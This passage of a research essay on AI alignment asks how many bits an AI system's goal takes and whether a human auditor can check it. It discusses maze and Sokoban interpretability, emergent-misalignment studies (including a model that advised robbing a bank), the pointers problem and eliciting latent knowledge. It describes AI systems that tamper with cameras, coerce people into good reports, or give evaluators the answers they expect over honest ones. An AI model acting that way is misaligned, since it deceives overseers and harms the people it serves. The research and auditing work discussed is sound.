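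The first analysis used only the agent's behavior. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A formula using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, was right 82.4% of the time, which removes about 38% of the errors. The formula's three weights and a constant take 64 bits at 16 bits each.

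The researchers then examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze, for 32,768 numbers in all. In 11 of the channels, the high values followed the cheese's position. When the researchers set one number in one of those 11 to 5.5, the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This is a small version of the retargeting that Wentworth proposes. The edit takes 31 bits to specify, 15 to pick out the number and 16 to give its new value, while the whole network takes 112 million bits at 32 bits per parameter.

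The edit only partly controls the agent, and works less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. In small mazes, the average probability per step of heading straight for the chosen square was 0.65 with one channel edited and 0.70 with all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

The 31 bits also may not describe a goal. They change where the network represents the cheese, which is more like giving it a false belief than a new desire. The weights still contain the competing tendencies to go to the cheese and to the corner, and nobody has counted how many bits those take.

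### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game without a built-in model of it. They used simple formulas with 160 numbers each to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. The predictions were far better when based on the network's activity than when based on the board itself.

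The answers for all 64 squares form a plan that takes about 300 bits to write down. To check that the network uses the plan, Bush and colleagues added signals to its activity that represented a longer route. The agent followed the longer route in 90 to 99% of levels when the route was for the agent itself, depending on which layer they edited, and in 56 to 81% when it was for a box. Random signals of similar strength had this effect in at most 34% of levels.

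Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, tried to label all 96 channels of a network of the same design. They found that 59 carry the plan. Erasing what those channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. They couldn't label 21 channels. Even in the main labeled groups, a linear formula based on the labels correlated with the channels' activity at only about 0.5 to 0.8, though the researchers consider this a lower bound.

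The 300 bits describe a plan, which is different in every level, while the goal is whatever makes the plans end with boxes on targets. In this network the goal doesn't seem to be stored in one place. Some weights start paths at the boxes and the targets, others extend them a square at a time, and others cancel paths that run into walls. "Put the boxes on the targets" summarizes their combined effect well, but an auditor couldn't read that goal from any single part of the network.

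### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice told them to rob a bank.

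Advice about cars contains no information about banks, so the training must have drawn on something the model already had. Wang and colleagues also got the effect from reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer, much less information than written examples provide. They conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify".

The researchers then compared the model's activity before and after training, using a dictionary of 2.1 million features, so picking out one feature takes 21 bits. Adding the direction of one feature, which they call a "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the bad behavior.

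*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In the most striking case, one feature out of about 262,000 in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. Only a fifth of the features selected as likely candidates caused any misalignment.

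Other edits change the weights. A *low-rank adapter* leaves a weight matrix as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to it. At rank 1, these are a single column and a single row. For a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, an adapter of rank $r$ has

$$r\,(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$$

numbers. Vetter and colleagues note that in 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with rank-1 adapters. If one matrix has 14,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, sizes assumed here for illustration, its rank-1 adapter has 19,000 numbers. Vetter and colleagues used rank 32 throughout each model. For Qwen2.5-7B that comes to about 81 million numbers, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026).

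| Edit that produces misalignment | What the reader already has | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One feature in Gemma 3 27B, with its strength | The model and the dictionary of features | 34 |
| The same feature written out as a direction | The model | 86,000 |
| A rank-1 adapter on one matrix | The model | 304,000 |
| Rank-32 adapters throughout Qwen2.5-7B | The model | 1.3 billion |

Each figure is an upper limit on the conditional description length of the behavior the edit produces, because a shorter edit might produce the same behavior. The largest figure is nearly 40 million times the smallest, so the size of a training update is a poor guide to how much the model learned.

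### Whether the short edit describes the same thing

A short edit describes only the behavior it produces, which may differ from the behavior that training produced. We therefore can't conclude that the 81 million numbers contain only about 34 bits of misalignment.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared models trained on insecure code with models that were only instructed to act evil. An instruction of 100 characters takes 800 bits. An AI judge gave the instructed models an average evil score of 50 out of 100 and the trained models 28. The two groups also misbehaved on different prompts. The trained models were worst on prompts whose internal representation was close to that of the training data. The correlation between this distance and the evil score averaged −0.75 for the trained models and −0.08 for the instructed ones. An auditor who explained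 the trained model as "it acts evil" would therefore be wrong about when it does so. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activity before the training could predict which questions it would later answer badly.

Li and colleagues doubt that there is one general direction for misalignment. In Olmo 3.1 32B, training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice produced similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The medical and insecure-code directions had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

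*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable the phenomenon is. In its experiments, a misaligned model seemed to recover almost immediately after a few good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths matched, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behavior. The paper found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

In the standard tests, researchers ask a model a few dozen questions at most and grade the answers. A model can recommend robbing a bank without pursuing any goal, so these experiments measure the size of a change in behavior. Treating that as a change of goal requires a further assumption.

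### A direction is not a description

A commenter's point about elephants, raised against the bottleneck argument, also applies to these counts. The 34 bits that make Gemma 3 27B misaligned don't contain a description of evil. In another model, even the full direction, which is made up of about 5,400 numbers, would represent something else or nothing.

The information is in the weights that respond to the direction. Suppose 30 later layers each multiply it by matrices with 50,000 outputs in total. The weights that multiply it directly would then be 1.5 million numbers, or 24 million bits at 16 bits each. This figure is too low, because the meaning of those outputs depends on further weights. The upper limit is the whole model, about 430 billion bits, but most of that has nothing to do with evil. The length we want is the share of the weights that a model needs to represent the concept, and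 there is no accepted way to measure it.

To find out where the features get their content, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the features. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Training a model on those documents didn't reliably make it misaligned, but training it on question-and-answer pairs that an AI had written from the same material did.

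All this is consistent with the pointer view, but it limits what an auditor learns from finding that a goal is small. An auditor who reads "feature 16,410" in a printout has the whole pointer but still has to find out what the feature means.

### Why behavior alone doesn't settle the goal

The cheese formula and the misalignment tests both start from behavior, and the same behavior can fit opposite goals if the planner is reversed too. Let $\pi$ be an agent's policy, meaning what it does in every situation. A planner $p$ and a reward $R$ fit the agent if $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove, more generally, that any reward fits the agent when paired with some planner.

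The natural remedy is to choose the simplest pair. To see why it fails, take an agent whose entire policy is two lines long:

```
coin on the right: move right
coin on the left:  move right
```

At least four pairs fit:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for moving right, 0 for moving left | Choose the move with the highest reward |
| −1 for moving right, 0 for moving left | Choose the move with the lowest reward |
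| 0 for everything | Ignore the reward and move right |
| 1 for moving toward the coin, 0 otherwise | Choose the move with the highest reward, but if the coin is on the left, move right |

The last pair describes an agent that wants the coin and has a bad habit. A preference for simplicity rules it out, because describing both the desire and the habit takes the most words. If the agent is a person, though, this description might well be true.

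The general proof works the same way. Take any pair that fits. Running its planner on its reward gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into a pair like one of the first three. In any reasonable language, those pairs $(p', R')$ therefore satisfy

$$K(p', R') \le K(p, R) + c$$

for every pair $(p, R)$ that fits, where $c$ is small. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that we know everything it would do. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a reasonable account of a human being is much longer than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength.

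Access to the internals can rule out some of the pairs. If the agent stores a value for each move and chooses the higher one, swapping the two values will make it go left. If it ignores the reward, as in the third row, no such swap will work. The first two rows are harder to tell apart because they describe the same comparison with the signs reversed. The agent makes the same move in both, but if someone gave it a better planner, the agent in the second row would go left.

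Taufeeque and colleagues studied a Sokoban agent that tends to take short routes, and traced this tendency to its planner. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, so an observer would naturally infer from its behavior that its learned reward included a cost for long routes, but the researchers found no such cost in the network. The network extends every path at about the same speed, and the shortest one usually connects a box to a target first. Using this knowledge, the researchers got the agent to take the longer of two routes.

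Even so, they had to decide which activity to count as the network's values. They say the channels holding the plan also resemble a value function, so the distinction between planner and reward is partly a matter of interpretation, even with access to the whole network.

### Larger models

Larger models may need even shorter edits. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on math word problems from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers, or 208 bits. Ordinary supervised training of 13 numbers raised it only to 83%. Larger models needed fewer numbers to get close to their best score. The researchers suggest that the models already contained the mathematical knowledge, and that training mainly changed their style, for instance by making their answers longer.

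If goals follow the same trend, a more capable system's goal would take fewer bits to specify, but the world model needed to interpret those bits would keep growing. However, Morris and colleagues studied only mathematics, and it may be easier to bring out a skill that a model already has than to install a lasting goal.

The evidence on which models are most susceptible to misalignment is mixed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 13 models on insecure code and found that larger ones generally became more misaligned. The effect was largest in DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and close to zero in the smallest models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found that the two newest, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, were the least susceptible, though newer models weren't consistently better. Neither result shows how many bits the change takes.

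The goals found so far would look short even if most goals were long, because the methods used to find them select for goals that are compact and that people already have words for. Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels by looking at pictures of the network's activity for something that moved with the cheese, which they could do because they knew that cheese mattered. Vetter and colleagues chose their candidate features by reading short descriptions of them. The same methods would probably miss a goal in a much more capable system if it were spread over thousands of features or concerned something people have no name for.

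## What checking a short pointer requires

Suppose the auditor's printout says "maximize quantity 417", and everyone agrees that this is the system's whole goal. The auditor still has to find out what quantity 417 means, which depends on the system's world model $w$. If $h$ is the auditor's own picture of the world, the shortest description of the goal for this reader satisfies, up to small terms,

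$$K(g \mid h) \le K(w \mid h) + K(g \mid w).$$

The pointer might be 25 bits long, while the world model it points into might take up terabytes. An auditor needs far less than the whole model to understand the pointer if they already have a word for what it picks out, quantity 417. The note "quantity 417 is how well people are" takes only 280 bits. But a false note could be just as short, so someone has to check it against the world model. Whether short pointers make auditing easy depends largely on how much work that check takes.

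### Caring about things nobody observes

Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* begins with an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks the person to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a similar one without the genocide. If pictures of other worlds show mass graves, probably in news reports, the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

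Let $u(X)$ be how good a world is, where $X$ stands for everything the person cares about, including whether strangers are alive and happy. The person can only report

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid \text{pictures}],$$

which is their estimate from what they saw. An AI that maximizes this estimate has a reason to control the pictures.

Having the AI maximize $u(X)$ itself may not fix this, because $X$ consists of variables in the person's own world model, and some of them may match nothing outside it. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, when there are no ghosts. "Tree" does match something in the world, since looking at one tree helps predict what others will be like, and even an alien could notice that pattern. Without a general way to match such variables to the world, an AI can either use the person's model and inherit its mistakes, or use its own better model, in which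 the things the person values may not be defined.

Later discussion of the essay separated several difficulties. One is that people can't examine a whole world, so somebody has to say how they would judge it if they could. The hidden genocide is mostly a case of this. Another is a mismatch of concepts, which would remain even for a person with unlimited time. Many psychologists think that depression is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single condition behind them. People who couldn't grasp this might simply want depression gone, while an AI might model every symptom and have no variable for depression. The AI's more detailed knowledge should make it a better helper, but it's unclear what it should aim for. Persuading people that they were cured would clearly be wrong.

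The same discussion suggests a standard: people should have good reason to believe that the AI's estimates track the truth about what they care about, even if the two sets of concepts don't match. A patient can trust a good psychiatrist to judge how depressed they are better than they can themselves, without knowing the psychiatrist's theory. Meeting this standard would be much easier for the auditor than translating the whole world model. The auditor would need evidence that quantity 417 rises and falls with how well people are, including in situations where people would be fooled.

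### Two referents that almost always agree

Suppose quantity 417 is either "people are well" or "people report being well", and that these differ in one ordinary situation in a million. To find out which it is, the auditor needs at least one case where they differ. The chance that $n$ random cases include none is $(1 - 10^{-6})^n$, and for this to be at most 5%,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 10^{-6})} \approx 3.0 \text{ million}.$$

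A system with the wrong referent would pass a million random checks 37% of the time.

Even three million cases are enough only if the auditor can tell in each one whether people really are well. An auditor who relies on what people say will record agreement in the cases that matter, however many they check. If the auditor discovers the truth in a tenth of the cases that matter, they need to check 30 million cases.

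The rate of one in a million is also a poor guide to what a powerful system would do. Suppose the system compares a million plans, and reports of well-being would be accurate under all but one. Under that plan, the system frightens everyone into reporting perfect well-being. A system that wants good reports will pick that plan because it scores highest, so the referents differ for the plan it carries out. Even a rare disagreement can therefore do as much harm as the missing clause in Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile.

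The auditor can do much better by looking for cases where the referents come apart, such as a town whose mayor punishes complaints. The shares in this table are assumptions:

| Where the cases come from | Share in which the referents differ | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million |
| Situations where people have a reason to misreport | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
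| Constructed cases, half of which work as intended | 1 in 2 | 5 |

Researchers already construct cases like this for lie detectors, which are meant to detect from a language model's internal activity whether it is being honest. A detector trained on plain true and false statements might instead learn to detect whether the model is following its instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) therefore adds "forced-opposite" examples, in which following the instruction no longer predicts which answer counts as honest.

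Constructed cases can only distinguish between referents that somebody has thought of. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) make a related point about exams in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. A few questions can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand it in familiar ways, but an AI that misunderstands it in some other way could pass the same exam. So five cases that would be enough to check a human employee might not be enough to check an AI, because its quantity 417 could be a third thing that agrees with well-being in all five.

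An auditor with access to the system's internals can test which referent it uses without waiting for a case where the two differ. If the system has one variable for well-being and another for reports, the auditor can change either one in any ordinary case and see whether the system's choices change. Mini and colleagues did something like this when they edited a maze-solving network's internal representation of where the cheese was. Suppose such a test is right 90% of the time, and the auditor initially thinks the two referents are equally likely. If two independent tests agree, the odds that their shared result is correct are 81 to 1, a probability of about 98.8%. But repeating a test with the same mislabeled variable would add no evidence. The auditor has to know which variable represents well-being, and that is close to the original question.

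### Eliciting latent knowledge

Checking would be simpler if the system could tell the auditor the information it has. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, look for a way to train a system to do that. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond using machinery too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the system's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on simple cases where people know the answer.

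Two different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* finds what the system's world model represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people. If the people labeling the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

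Christiano and colleagues consider separating the two with constructed cases, in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people, and then labels what really happened. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could devise. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training might add to the system's knowledge faster than anyone could explain it. So the auditor's five constructed cases are enough only while somebody understands the relevant tricks well enough to build and label the cases.

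"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers favoring the simpler reporter. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary from the system's concepts to ours. But the model of human reasoning has a fixed length, and the dictionary may keep growing with the system's world model. Suppose the model of human reasoning takes a gigabyte, and the dictionary entry for "the diamond is in the room" takes a megabyte if the system thinks in terms of solid objects. Suppose the entry also becomes ten times longer each time the system's physics moves a level further from ours, to molecules, then atoms, then fields. After three steps, the entry takes a gigabyte too. After a fourth, it takes ten gigabytes, and a preference for simplicity selects the human simulator.

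Christiano and colleagues don't consider the physics example very realistic, but they think translation may already be complex for existing networks. A pointer to one concept needs only about 10 more bits if the world model has a thousand times as many concepts, so the pointer's length is almost no guide to the length of the translation.

Another proposal is to reward reporters that use only the early stages of the system's reasoning, on the assumption that the system predicts what happens before it predicts what the camera shows. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever and only then decides whether to steal it. The system can then predict what people will believe before it can predict what will be true, so a reporter that uses only the early stages would report the belief. They found no objection that rules out every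 penalty on computing time, and left some versions for further research.

In 2021 they were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress toward a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. There is still no general solution. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the problem a precise form. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. If $Y$ is the thing asked about and $o$ is what the system observes, the answer $y$ is honest when

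$$P_{\text{system}}(Y = y \mid o) \ge P_{\text{system}}(Y = \hat y \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible answer } \hat y.$$

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable system will give the evaluator's answers rather than honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that judges systems only by their behavior can't guarantee an honest system. This second result doesn't establish how likely a dishonest system is. Real training could still favor honest systems for other reasons, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that examine a system's internals. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so training on behavior can't guarantee honesty even without the pointers problem.

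Experiments on easier versions of the problem have gone better. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's being female, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to recover the secret was to write the beginning of a reply and let the model finish it. *MechELK* (2026) combines several interpretability tools and reports finding the hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report what the model knows.

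All of this work was limited to cases where the researchers could recognize the right answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get past that limit by training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each one is. In deployment, the model is supposed to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. That could work, but "ideal evaluator" is itself a pointer, and it could mean someone who knows everything the model knows or a very careful person with the usual human concepts.

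### A referent that moves

A pointer that passes a check may later pick out something else. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activity of Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones. Their first direction worked until they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it some reversed answers, after which the direction marked false answers as true. They then fitted a new direction using opposite-day examples as well, much as the auditor would add constructed cases.

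The new direction still worked on opposite day, but not in every conversation. The researchers replayed a script in which the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The direction reversed for questions about chakras but stayed roughly the same for general questions. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to 0%. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. Adding the same direction to the model's activity sometimes had opposite effects on its behavior at different points in a conversation.

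Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and had not changed its beliefs. Science fiction stories had much less effect than conversations. They tested only a few conversations, and they studied a direction for truth rather than a goal. Still, the result gives an auditor who has verified what feature 417 means in short prompts some reason to doubt that it means the same thing in long ones.

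Further training could change the referent more permanently. If a system learns that depression is a cluster of symptoms, it may split its old variable for depression, and a goal that pointed to that variable will then point to one of the pieces or to nothing. The auditor would therefore have to repeat the check after every substantial update, which is feasible with five constructed cases but not with three million random ones.

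### Options outside human concepts

A superhuman system may also have options that human concepts don't clearly cover. Nobody can give a direct example of an option that people couldn't think of, so Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines humans who serve ants. In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near the colonies, which seems like exactly what an ant would want. But they end up covering much of the land with anteater farms so they can release anteaters beside the colonies and spear them, and some ants get eaten. The ants couldn't have foreseen this and can't understand it afterwards.

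Conitzer then tries restrictions on what the humans may do. If they may take only actions that ants would recognize, they can lead an ant with a deadly fungal infection away from its colony but can't develop a drug against the fungus, and many colonies collapse. If they may do whatever ants would want with better understanding, a council has to decide whether ants would like to travel near the speed of light and watch other colonies develop faster. That question may have no answer, because an ant that understood it would no longer be much like an ant.

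This is a problem for constructed cases, since no ant could have put an anteater farm in a test. But the ants could have objected to the result, because they understand "more of us get eaten" even though they don't understand "farm". Similarly, an auditor may be able to check what a plan does to people without understanding how it works, provided somebody can predict those effects honestly. The spaceship is harder, because the ants can't judge even the outcome using their concepts.

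Conitzer acknowledges that the gap between people and AI may be smaller than the one between ants and people. Perhaps people could understand anything important with enough time and help. He doubts it, because people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. But they have built reliable technology on it, so a poor intuitive grasp doesn't always prevent useful judgments.

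### Whether approximate agreement is enough

Defenders of short pointers can reply that the concepts that matter are robust, so that a system's version will be close enough to ours. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem that supports this. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two observations, and the first has a natural latent $\Lambda^A$, a shared summary that either observation reveals. Any variable $\Lambda^B$ with which the second agent accounts for what the observations have in common must then determine it:

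$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) = 0.$$

This is true however differently the second agent thinks. Natural latents are the only variables in this setting with this guarantee. If $\Lambda^A$ is only approximately a natural latent, the entropy is small instead of zero.

If well-being shows up separately in people's health, in how they spend their time and in what they say, it may be close to a natural latent. But a commenter in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* points out that people often care about things that ordinary sensor data is far from enough to determine. What someone feels may be one of them. According to the reply, the theorem isn't known to hold when the two agents' predictions agree only approximately.

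By the theorem, $\Lambda^B$ determines $\Lambda^A$, but calculating $\Lambda^A$ from $\Lambda^B$ could still take many steps. The failure the auditor is looking for can also be present when the entropy is small. If "people are well" and "people report being well" differ in one case in a million, then, given the reports, the uncertainty about whether people are well is at most about 0.00002 bits, so by this measure the two are almost the same concept.

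Better evidence would come from more demanding tests. Wentworth's 2025 update to *The Plan* proposes testing the theory on many ordinary physical systems. Success would show that concepts like temperature carry over, which is only weak evidence that well-being does too. *A Test Suite for Concepts* says that work on natural latents still has too few precisely worked examples.

A more direct test is whether a concept stays accurate under optimization. Researchers could take a system's concept of well-being, have the system pick the thousand highest-scoring plans out of a billion, and investigate those plans thoroughly enough to learn how people would fare. If none of the thousand turned out badly, researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such top-scoring plans would. If a hundred did, the concept wouldn't be robust, however well it worked on ordinary plans. Repeating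 the test with more capable systems, and after further training, would show whether the errors were growing. Researchers could also compare the ratings of several separately trained systems, but agreement wouldn't be enough, because the systems may all have learned about well-being from what people report.

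## How much information a person can check

An auditor running these tests, or just reading the printout, would soon reach the limits of their attention. Neuroscientists have tried to measure those limits in bits, the unit of description length, so we can estimate how long a person would need to check a goal of a given size.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements from most of a century of experiments and contests. They conclude that people act, perceive and memorize at about 10 bits per second. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, so only about one bit in 100 million affects what a person does.

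Their simplest example is typing. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit for someone who knows the text so far. The typist's rate is therefore

$$10\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{second}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{second}}.$$

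How hard the typist strikes each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. Typists slow down sharply when they type random letters, so finger speed doesn't seem to be the main limit.

Memory contests measure how fast people take in information without depending on how fast they move their fingers. A deck of 52 cards can be in $52!$ different orders, or about $2^{226}$, so memorizing a shuffled deck means taking in about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder studied the cards for 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. The record for binary digits is 1,467 in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second. Zheng and Meister think their rougher estimates are probably right to within a factor of two.

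The earlier bound on the length of a person's values assumed a rate of a million bits per second. At 10 bits per second, a 30-year-old's experience comes to about 790 megabytes, roughly the size of the genome, instead of 79 terabytes. This lowers the bound to about 1.5 gigabytes.

That holds only if experience can't shape the brain faster through some unconscious route. Zheng and Meister discuss experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and their visual systems partly adapted. The kittens saw edges over a range of about 40 degrees of orientations instead of the usual 180, which takes only $\log_2(180/40)$, or about 2 bits, to learn. A few examples like this can't exclude a faster route, but Zheng and Meister know of no convincing proposal for one.

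### Higher estimates and objections

A study of 17 languages put the information rate of speech at about 39 bits per second. According to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary by the French research agency CNRS, this figure is the number of bits per syllable times the number of syllables per second. A syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, depending on the language, so reaching 39 bits per second would take about eight syllables a second at 5 bits each, or about five at 8 bits each.

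*From "um" to "yeah"* (Bergey and DeDeo, 2024) estimates that English conversation carries about 13 bits per second, a third of that rate. It used a language model to estimate how surprising each word was, given more than half a minute of earlier talk. "Protein" is a fairly rare word, for example, but it's no surprise at the end of "people need to eat more fish, which provides healthy protein". Words carried about 4 bits each on average. Much of the gap between 39 and 13 bits per second therefore comes from how much the listener is assumed to know already.

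Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times in December 2024 that the 10-bit figure leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them, he said, would give "a vastly higher bit rate". In 2025 he and a colleague published a critique in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. But he also told the newspaper that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which include auditing.

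*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) raises the possibility that people have a faster inner stream of plans or ideas that never shows in their behavior. Nobody has measured one. If it exists, an auditor might be able to consider more than they could report. The memory contests show no sign of it, even though they allow plenty of time for answers.

### Reading, code review and refereeing

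In an appendix on how long an explanation can be before people can't use it, Suzuki and Wang cite an average silent reading speed of 238 words a minute for nonfiction. At 4.6 characters a word, that is about 18 characters per second, or 18 bits per second if each character carries 1 bit. Zheng and Meister estimate 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, based on the 7 to 9 letters a reader takes in with each glance.

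Suzuki and Wang count every character as 8 bits and assume the reader never stops, which gives about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, someone could read a small model of a billion 16-bit parameters in four years. The rate seems far too high. People read English quickly because they can guess much of what comes next, and they can't do that with a list of weights. At 10 bits per second, reading the same model would take about 51 years without sleep.

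Memory is even more limited. The record for reciting digits of π, cited by Suzuki and Wang, is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits. That is 29 kilobytes, about a quarter of Byrnes's guess for the size of the innate drives in the human hypothalamus.

Checking is slower than reading. Software companies often advise code reviewers to cover no more than a few hundred lines an hour, because faster reviewers miss more faults. A reviewer who covers 300 lines an hour, at 40 characters a line, checks about 3 characters per second, less than a fifth of ordinary reading speed. The 3,000 lines in Byrnes's estimate would take 10 hours to review and less than two to read.

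Refereeing a mathematical proof can be much slower still. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof had about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. A panel of 12 referees spent about four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but that they couldn't check all the computer calculations. At 238 words a minute, one person could read the text in about 11 hours. If each referee gave the proof only a tenth of their working time, together they spent 9,600 hours on it, more than 800 times as long as it takes to read the text once.

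People can also miss mistakes in short proofs. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. An auditor who approves a three-page goal could miss a mistake in the same way, and might have less time to find it.

### A budget for the auditor

A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.2 million seconds. At 10 bits per second, the auditor can take in 72 million bits in that time, or 9 megabytes.

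| What the auditor takes in | Size | Working time at 10 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's illustrative goal | 1,000 bytes | 13 minutes |
| Innate drives in the hypothalamus | 120 KB | 27 hours |
| The human genome | 750 MB | 83 years |
| A small language model | 8 GB | 890 years |
| A trillion weights at 8 bits each | 1 TB | 111,000 years |

These sizes assume that every bit is new to the reader. A goal of 1,000 fully compressed bytes would fill 8,000 characters of ordinary English, or just under three pages, which people read in about seven minutes. Using the speech study's rate of 39 bits per second instead of 10 divides all the times by about four, but the trillion weights would still take 28,000 years.

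An auditor could instead examine the features that interpretability tools extract from a model. Spending a minute on each of the 33.5 million that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet would take about 280 years. Skipping the 65% that never became active in their sample would reduce this to 98 years. In a minute, the auditor could take in only about 600 bits, while writing out one feature's direction might take 160,000. The auditor would have time to read a few examples of text that activate the feature, but not the numbers that define it.

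The time needed to tell "people are well" from "people report being well" varies even more with the choice of cases. At a minute per case, the three million ordinary cases would take 25 years of full-time work, the 2,995 cases where people have a reason to misreport would take 50 hours, and the five constructed cases would take five minutes. Choosing better cases therefore saves far more time than any plausible increase in reading speed.

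### What the budget leaves out

The limit of 10 bits per second applies to what a person extracts from the data, and people can scan far more. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits per second, and the visual system processes all parts of an image in parallel. Mini and colleagues found their cheese channels by looking at pictures that held about a million bits. Absorbing that much would take 29 hours at 10 bits per second, but a patch that moves with the cheese stands out at a glance. This works only for patterns that the eye can pick out, and encrypted instructions would look like static.

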